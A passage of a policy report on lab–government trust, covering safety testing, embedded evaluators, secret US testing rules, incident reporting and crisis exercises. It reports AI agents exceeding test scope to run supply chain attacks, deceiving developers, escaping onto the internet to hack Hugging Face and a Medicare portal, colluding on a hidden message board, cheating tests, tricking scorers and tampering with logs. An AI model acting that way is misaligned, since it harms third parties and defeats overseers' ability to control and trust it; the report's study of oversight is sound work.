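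The lab now knows whether the testers kept the weakness confidential, and the testers know how quickly the lab fixes what they find. Anthropic's work with the two institutes began as consultations and grew into access at several stages of development, which fits the advice to take modest steps and make each a little larger. But neither company published any measure of trust, so they may have given more access because it helped find more bugs rather than because trust had grown.

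An intelligence agency that learns of a weakness may prefer to keep it for its own use rather than report it to the lab, particularly if people in a rival country use the model. The lab could not tell, because it sees only what the agency reports. Private testers pose less of this risk.

### Deciding what to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and the AI Security Institute and NIST then referred readers to those posts. So the public learned about most of these weaknesses from the companies that had fixed them, in posts that described the collaboration as a success. The posts are specific enough to be useful, but the companies chose what to disclose. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but did not say how many had found a serious problem.

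UK AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of independence, since no lab would have wanted it. AISI gave the model a security test with a defined scope in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model went outside that scope and carried out a supply chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

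| Model | Runs with a completed supply chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

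AISI cautioned that it had turned off the OpenAI filters that would normally block such behaviour, and that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI judged it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The report may have harmed OpenAI less than the headline suggests. The software security company Socket had discussed AISI's evaluation by 8 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so AISI's post three weeks later was not a complete surprise. The finding also did not keep the model off the market.

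AISI's next report on an OpenAI model, the Zero Energy result in December, included a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this in its reply and stressed that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber. So the company had kept AISI's access open after an embarrassing report, or at least had not closed it for long. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure to accept outside scrutiny at the time. But a tester that loses access whenever it publishes bad news cannot stay honest for long, and UK AISI has so far not had to choose between keeping its access and publishing such news.

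### Why outsiders cannot check a system card

For most models, the main public evidence about safety is the system card, which the lab writes itself. Outsiders have few ways to check its results. The lab may have tested an earlier version of the model, or one without safeguards, and the public can use neither. It usually keeps the most sensitive test questions private, because they could teach someone how to do harm or end up in training data and inflate later models' scores. Outsiders also cannot tell how many tests the lab ran but left out of the card.

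Tests by different people can also rank the same models differently. Socket describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra, the newer model, drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In UK AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed supply chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct because the tasks were different, and neither would have been enough alone to compare the models.

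A joint test gives outsiders a second source of evidence about a model. Its value depends on whether the testers can find faults that the lab missed or would rather not mention. In an invented example, one model in five has a serious fault, and labs disclose half of these faults in their system cards and never report one that doesn't exist. A model with a clean card, meaning one that lists no serious fault, then has an 11% chance of a hidden fault. If independent testers catch 70% of the faults that the cards leave out, a clean report from them lowers that chance to about 4%. If they only repeat what the lab has told them, their clean report leaves it at 11%.

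### Sharing datasets and evaluations

The 2023 workshop also recommended that labs share datasets and evaluations, partly because a small company may not be able to afford someone who can write a good test for biological weapons. Results from different tests are also hard to compare. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an attempt to solve both problems. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, agreed to develop evaluations with the American institute that later became CAISI. A developer of any size could test its model once and choose to share the result with a network of government institutes in ten countries.

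A government can also help build a safeguard without sharing its secrets. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The approach is much safer to share than the knowledge behind it, and Anthropic planned to share it with other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that each could build its own version with the agency.

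In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported on tests of each other's public models. Each had run its own evaluations on the other's models with some external safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's models, especially when users tried to misuse them, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks. Each company let its main rival publish criticism of its products, but the stakes were modest because the models were already on the market and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results came out.

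A test becomes less informative as it circulates, because developers can train a model to pass it, either on purpose or because the questions have spread across the internet. Exam boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus but keeping the exam questions secret. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found, could support a similar approach for AI. OpenAI writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that the foundation will turn international standards into open specifications for practical assessments. Labs and governments could then agree on how to run a test while the testers kept their questions secret.

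### Evaluators inside the labs

Government institutes mostly see finished or nearly finished models. An evaluator inside a lab could watch the training, question the staff and find out why a model misbehaves. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-level access. His promise followed a summer of incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

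On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary and leaves most practical questions to the companies.

By late November the two labs that made the original pledge had named five evaluators between them. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

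| Lab | Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, led by its AI business Faculty | How Anthropic trains, builds and deploys models |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment (whether models do what people intend) and monitoring, chiefly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
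| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are unusually clear. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The terms are weaker on conversations with staff, because Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so.

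The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the deal falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each team of evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs, but an employee would see much more. This criticism seems right, although the agreements cover only a first phase and OpenAI may widen them.

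Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different problem, because Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic concedes that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

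Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from employee-level access than they should, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

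These evaluators are an imperfect substitute for a government's own testers because the lab chooses them and sets their terms, and they may lack secret information that officials can use. OpenAI itself has called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI.

### The American framework and the dispute over its secrecy

The US government has been building a second testing arrangement and has kept its terms secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary framework for the most capable models, after systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The agencies finished it by their deadline at the start of August. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests measure how well a model can hack,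 and the government can invite a lab to take part but not compel it.

The public order outlines the process. A developer asks the government whether its model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and officials decide using classified tests. If it is, the government can have up to 30 days of access before anyone else, and selected "trusted partners" can then use the model early. The framework should set out the details, including rules on confidentiality, computer security and intellectual property. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials planned to show these details only to participating companies.

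On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified tests. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies outside the framework cannot know why officials left them out. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds on the group's behalf that the administration has used regulation to favour some companies over others, so the public should not have to assume it is acting in good faith.

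The complaint also casts doubt on whether participation is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Protect Democracy alleges that within ninety minutes the public had lost access to two of the company's models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A lab that saw this may join a voluntary framework because it is afraid to refuse. Its participation would then reveal little about its intentions, since a lab with something to hide would be just as afraid.

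In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the request, but it then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director refused in a letter dated 30 October, which became public in the following days. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI disputes, goes through the index attached to the letter. The office had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

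| What the office withheld | Stated grounds |
|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to labs naming trusted partners | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |
| A draft executive order on AI security | Confidential advice within government |

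The reasons for protecting these records are stronger for some than for others. Officials drew the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, and a hostile state would want to know which organisations have early access to a model that can hack. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework need the same protection, especially any that cover ordinary contract terms.

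The national security exemption also applies only to information the government has properly classified. In August, a White House official defended the secrecy but acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or someone classified it later. A judge may have to decide, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

### Who can rely on a secret test

Participating labs have the strongest reason to rely on the framework, because they know what officials have promised to protect. The government can rely on the results to the extent that its testers are competent. Neither side needs the terms to be public, and some secrecy probably helps them trust each other, since a lab will show more to testers who keep what they see confidential.

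If a hospital hears that the government has examined a model it wants to buy, it cannot tell whether the test was hard, whether the lab fixed what the testers found, or whether officials had the power to object. Testing is also voluntary, so if the hospital hears nothing about a model, it cannot tell whether officials found no fault with it or never examined it.

Allies have other ways to judge an American test, including their own tests and long experience of sharing intelligence with Washington. But Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. If the United States insists on 30 days of exclusive access, UK AISI may have to wait for models it could previously test at the same time as CAISI.

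Testers could help outsiders, without exposing the test questions, by publishing which version of a model they examined, for how long and with which safeguards off, and whether the lab could block their findings. UK AISI gave much of this information about GPT-6 Astra without publishing a guide to the attacks.

A joint test that builds trust between a lab and its own government can make a rival government more suspicious of both. Officials in Beijing who read about the framework learn that American agencies can study a model's hacking ability for up to a month before anyone else has access to the model. They cannot see whether those agencies are looking for dangers to fix or a weapon to use, and a promise from Washington would not settle the question.

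## Reporting threats and incidents

Incidents are unplanned, and often only the lab knows that one has happened. An incident report therefore shows a government whether the lab will volunteer bad news that it could have kept to itself. A joint test can't show this, because the lab and the government agree in advance when it will take place and what it will cover.

### How a report travels

A lab may discover an incident in old logs, or the victim may spot an intruder. Staff then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report and, if so, notify the victim, a government agency or both. The lab and the victim need to investigate together because only the lab has records of what its model did, and the victim has the records of what happened to its computers. Once they understand the weakness, they can warn others who share it, and eventually someone publishes an account of the incident.

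Computer security teams usually send a short early notice and follow it with fuller reports. If a lab finishes its investigation before notifying anyone, the victim remains exposed in the meantime, but if it publishes before the victim has repaired the weakness, it shows other attackers where to look. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, has a voluntary playbook for sharing such information about AI.

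Admitting a fault is a costly signal in Kydd's sense. The lab risks criticism, lawsuits and perhaps a police investigation, and it gains little if the fault would otherwise have stayed hidden. The victim can later check the lab's account against its own logs, and if they match, officials have a reason to believe the lab's next report.

A prompt incident report is better evidence of a lab's good faith than a late one. A lab that wants to hide an incident may still report it when a journalist or former employee seems about to reveal it, and outsiders can't tell that lab from a careful one that spent two months checking its facts. A lab that reports within a day or two has had little time to find out whether the incident would stay secret.

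### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, uses almost 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what followed.

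OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

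Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. It took the portal offline that evening, shortly after telling the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI had taken up to 54 of those days to notice the incident and 29 more to report it, and the Australian government had taken nine to tell its own leaders.

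Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He complained about both the delay and the use of a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, while OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, but it is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

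At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had learned to notify even with partial information and to contact several parts of a government at once. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The email is therefore a stronger sign of good faith than the ministers' anger suggests, because it disclosed a breach that the government's own systems had missed. But OpenAI lost most of the credit for disclosing it by waiting 29 days.

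The emails also show that officials worried about publicity. On 18 September a member of a minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was about to announce the breach. The agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so keeping the breach secret did less to protect it. If a lab and a government settled in advance who may publish and when, they would avoid having this argument during an incident.

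### Hugging Face and the outside investigators

Hugging Face acted on an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew they were responsible. The agents were taking an internal hacking test in July 2026 when they escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

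OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the break-in on 21 July. Hugging Face, the victim, then published its own technical account, so outsiders had a description from each side. OpenAI had said that its models were trying to solve the test and meant no harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. His conclusion is more credible than any assurance OpenAI could have given about itself because it comes from the victim.

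OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. Greenblatt's summary for Redwood, which has the same title (2026), describes about 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned message board, although their environments were meant to be separate. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system. They also tried to tamper with logs.

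However, OpenAI limited the investigation to the events of 7–13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of those weeks were outside the investigation's scope, so the investigators could explain in detail how the agents behaved but could say much less about how the company was run. A government deciding whether to rely on OpenAI needs to know about both.

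A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint, and wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already called for labs to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the lab's work.

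### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to break into other organisations. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had aimed at roughly 30 targets and succeeded against a few. During an investigation of about ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

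The public waited about two months for Anthropic's report, longer than it waited for OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face. The delay did less damage to trust because the victims and the authorities had heard much earlier. The incident was also easier to admit, since a lab that reports a foreign spy appears vigilant even if it has to concede that its safeguards failed at first, whereas a lab whose agent broke into a health portal has nobody else to blame. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that other defenders could have searched for in their own networks.

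| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June 2026 | 11–13 July 2026 | Detected mid-September 2025 |
| Who found it | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic |
| First notice | OpenAI to Services Australia, 10 September | OpenAI to Hugging Face, which had already acted | Anthropic to affected organisations and authorities, within weeks |
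| First public account | Albanese, 24 September | Hugging Face, 16 July | Anthropic, 13 November |
| Main outside check | Government documents and a parliamentary inquiry | Hugging Face's own account; METR and Redwood | The victims' own records, mostly private |

A report about a foreign state's hackers also raises the question of what to tell that state. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents only in September 2026.

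### What counts, and what to leave out

The 2023 workshop did not settle which events should count as incidents. Shoker and colleagues suggested a possible distinction between a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The espionage campaign was misuse, but the two OpenAI cases fit neither description well. The models used their hacking skills for a purpose nobody had given them, and Kwon called the Medicare break-in "not super-sophisticated".

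Australian officials also disagreed about how serious the incident was. Services Australia rated its impact "low", and the briefing for its minister found no regulatory implications. Within a week, the prime minister expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. Both reactions are defensible, because the agent took little of value but had broken into a government system without being asked to. A definition of a reportable incident based on damage would exclude this case, while one based on behaviour would include it along with a great many trivial ones.

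A low reporting threshold is also expensive. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. A small lab could not afford that. An agency that received every minor finding might also overlook an important one, much as Services Australia overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half.

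The workshop participants also asked how a report can be accurate without exposing trade secrets or users' private data. Shoker and colleagues list remedies from other industries, including anonymised data, confidentiality agreements, security audits and trusted third parties. They suggest a body like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks in many countries. It could give a victim the full record of what a model did on the victim's systems, and send other organisations only a description of the weakness. Neither the victim nor the other organisations would need to see how the lab trained the model or what its other users had typed.

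If a third party removes the lab's name from a report, everyone can still learn from the mistake, but governments can't tell which labs report their mistakes. The workshop paper doesn't discuss this drawback. For reporting to build trust in a particular lab, the body that collects the reports would have to keep the names or share them with a few officials.

That leaves the workshop's question of why anyone would report at all. One answer is that the law makes them.

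### Legal duties to report

The European Union's AI Act and California law already require some reports, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act's reporting rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds precise deadlines.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
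| What triggers a report | Serious incidents, such as a death, grave harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe, injury from a loss of control or stolen model, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that markedly raises catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents, largely as in California |
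| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What is confidential | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports are exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | The state can withhold trade secrets and material that would endanger security |

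California's law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because the agent injured nobody and did not come close to causing a catastrophe. If a report had been required, a 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before the email, since OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August. The report would have gone to emergency officials in Sacramento. They may pass reports on, but the law does not require a lab to notify a foreign government whose website its agent has broken into. A country that wants to hear directly therefore needs its own law or an agreement with the lab.

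Australia has chosen to legislate. On 12 October the parliamentary inquiry advised the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading labs to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced that it would make labs report incidents "rapidly", open their models to outside evaluation and answer to a new regulator. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for serious misconduct. Australian law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said what counts as an incident, how quickly labs must report one or which companies the rules will cover.

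Britain has no such duty. UK AISI depends on labs' cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned in November that this does not guarantee they will disclose incidents. The parliamentary committee wants a law that covers both incidents and near misses.

### Do penalties discourage candour?

A lab that expects a fine for every fault it admits has a reason to hide its faults. Suppose an incident costs a lab 10 in fines and bad publicity if it comes out. If the lab doesn't report it, the government has a 20% chance of discovering it anyway, and would then add a fine, F, for hiding it. Reporting the incident costs the lab 10, while hiding it costs 0.2 × (10 + F) on average, so a lab that cares only about money will hide the incident unless F is more than 40.

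The government can change this calculation in two ways. It can promise not to punish labs for what they report. If reporting then costs a lab only 2, any extra fine for hiding is enough. Or it can raise its chance of discovery to 50%, and then the extra fine, F, only has to exceed 10.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

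The American aviation regulator set up a national reporting scheme, and in 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in around two million reports.

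Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes, and made it an offence not to report them. Reports to the country's air traffic control company rose from about 15 in the year before to more than 900 in the year after. Because the law introduced the duty and the protection together, it's impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer, although people have to know about a hazard before they can fix it.

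Protection from fines, on its own, would probably persuade fewer AI labs than pilots to report their mistakes. If a pilot stays silent, the co-pilot, a controller or a radar recording may still reveal the mistake. A lab may hold the only record of what its agent did, so it runs less risk by staying silent. A lab that reports an incident also has to consider how shareholders and customers will react, which a regulator cannot control.

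Fear of penalties does not obviously explain the Medicare delay either. OpenAI said it had waited to establish the facts. A company would be unlikely to admit that it feared prosecution, and ministers did raise the possibility that the agent had broken the law. But if the stated reason is true, a short deadline would have reduced the delay and immunity would not have. Voluntary deadlines may also help. By 18 September OpenAI had reportedly promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The company can drop that promise at any time, though Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome a legal duty.

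The Australian inquiry's final report combines the two approaches, much as Denmark did. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), it recommends clear deadlines and would bar regulators from using labs' mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate on their own and impose penalties for what they found. This seems the best available arrangement, provided that regulators have some way to find incidents that labs don't report, because otherwise a lab takes little risk by staying silent, however large the fine.

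Employees are the most obvious source of incident reports, since they see the logs. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, former lab employees told the British committee that contracts and financial pressure can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee judged Britain's whistleblower protections insufficient. California's law already forbids labs from retaliating against safety staff who report evidence of catastrophic danger to the authorities, but an engineer who found something like the Medicare break-in could not be sure that it qualified.

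## Rehearsing a crisis: exercises between labs and governments

An incident report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unopened for a day and a half. A morning's rehearsal might have exposed that problem before it could do harm. In a simulation exercise, people from labs and governments respond to an invented crisis and find out whom to call, who has the authority to decide and how long each step takes.

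### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers of a tabletop exercise start with an aim, which should be narrow enough that the players can fail, such as finding out whether the agency can reach the lab's security chief within an hour on a Sunday. If the aim is to "improve cooperation on AI", nobody can tell whether the exercise worked. The organisers then write a scenario that forces the players to attempt the task, and invite the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis.

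The exercise's organizers hold back most of the story and release it in pieces, called injects, such as a new log file or a call from a reporter. Each inject changes what the players know and requires a decision. A facilitator keeps asking who would make that decision, how long it would take and whether the law allows it.

Players speak frankly only if they know how their words will be used. Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This may not protect a lab enough when a regulator is taking part, because the regulator could act on an admission without naming the speaker. The lab may also want a written promise that officials will not use the exercise as evidence against it.

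The players discuss what went wrong as soon as the scenario ends, while they still remember it. The organisers then list the fixes needed, each with a deadline and a named person responsible, and the next exercise should start by checking that list.

In a live exercise, people act on working systems, while in a tabletop exercise they only talk through what they would do. An engineer in a tabletop exercise may say that she can restore a backup in an hour. If she has to do it, she may find that it takes nine hours and that nobody has the password. Live exercises are more expensive and can break things, so organisers often build copies of the real systems. Tabletop exercises are cheaper and better suited to questions of authority, because discussion is enough to reveal that two officials each think the other is in charge.

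Shoker and colleagues expect tabletop exercises to help states learn how each other's emergency procedures work and to make misunderstandings less likely in a real conflict. They add that these exercises are often used for teaching, so they could also count as training, which their list had left out.

### An invented exercise: the agent in the hospital

Suppose a lab, a hospital and a national cyber agency set aside four hours to test whether they can stop a runaway AI agent without harming patients. The lab sends its head of security, an engineer and a lawyer. The hospital sends its IT manager and a senior doctor. Officials from the cyber agency and the health ministry also take part, along with a police officer.

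In the first hour of the exercise, the organisers hand the lab an alert from its own monitoring system. An agent that was supposed to compare drug prices has been inside a hospital's network for six hours and has changed the password on the server that sends blood-test results to the wards. The lab has to decide what to shut down and whom to tell. Its head of security can stop this agent, but only the chief executive can stop every agent running on the same model, and in the scenario he is on a plane. She also has no phone number for the hospital. The agency official could reach the hospital's duty manager in 20 minutes but cannot order the hospital to disconnect anything. The government learns that a full shutdown depends on one person, and the lab learns that the agency can pass on a warning but not enforce it.

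In the second hour, the blood-test results stop arriving, and the hospital has to decide whether to disconnect its network. The doctor says her staff can work on paper for about four hours before they have to send ambulances elsewhere. The computer manager asks the AI lab for the new password and a full record of what the agent did. The engineer can read out the password at once, but the lawyer wants a day to review the record because it shows how the lab monitors its models.

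The police officer then mentions that she may have to treat the break-in as a crime, and the lawyer tells the engineer to stop answering questions. This is probably the most useful moment of the morning, because the lab learns that the agency cannot keep its information from the police, and the officials learn that the lab may stop helping when the hospital needs it most.

In the third hour, a journalist asks the hospital whether any patients have died, and the engineer discovers that the agent also broke into the systems of a hospital abroad. Nobody in the room knows whom to call in that country. The ministry wants to make a statement within 30 minutes, while the lab wants to check its facts first. They eventually agree on a two-sentence statement in which they admit the break-in and promise an update at a fixed time.

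The players spend the last hour on the list of repairs.

| Gap | Repair | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chief executive can stop every agent | Give two deputies the same power | Lab | 2 weeks |
| The lab cannot reach the hospital directly | Open a duty line that connects labs and hospitals at any hour | Cyber agency | 2 months |
| The lawyer needs a day to release the record | Agree on a shorter record that the lab can release within an hour | Lab and hospital | 1 month |
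| A police inquiry silences the lab | Settle in writing what the police may do with emergency information | Police and lab | 3 months |
| Nobody has a contact abroad | Exchange duty numbers with other health ministries | Health ministry | 3 months |

The exercise shows much less about what each side would sacrifice. The head of security may say that the lab would shut down every agent to protect one hospital. The lab loses nothing by saying so, but a real shutdown could cost it millions of dollars and anger its customers.

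### CISA's exercises with AI companies

On 13 June 2024, the US government held its first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, working through an attack on a system that used AI. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the defence department, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and several security firms. CISA did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta as participants, though its list ended with "other leading technology firms".

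CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), Clayton Romans, an associate director at the agency, said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact in the private sector when an AI incident happens, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. He also told CyberScoop that CISA was trying to establish a common vocabulary with companies new to the partnership. An "AI incident" could mean an attack on an AI system or a danger to a system built by an AI, and people who use the phrase differently could lose an hour before they notice.

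Scale AI hosted the second exercise at its headquarters in San Francisco, with more than 90 experts from government, finance and technology. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used it to test a draft of the agency's playbook for AI incidents. CISA later published the first exercise's scenario on that page so other organisations can run it themselves.

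CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It sets out how companies can share information about an incident and what the agency may do with that information. According to CISA's announcement, about 150 specialists contributed through the two exercises. Jen Easterly, who left office as CISA's director a few days later, promised in the announcement that the agency would update the playbook regularly.

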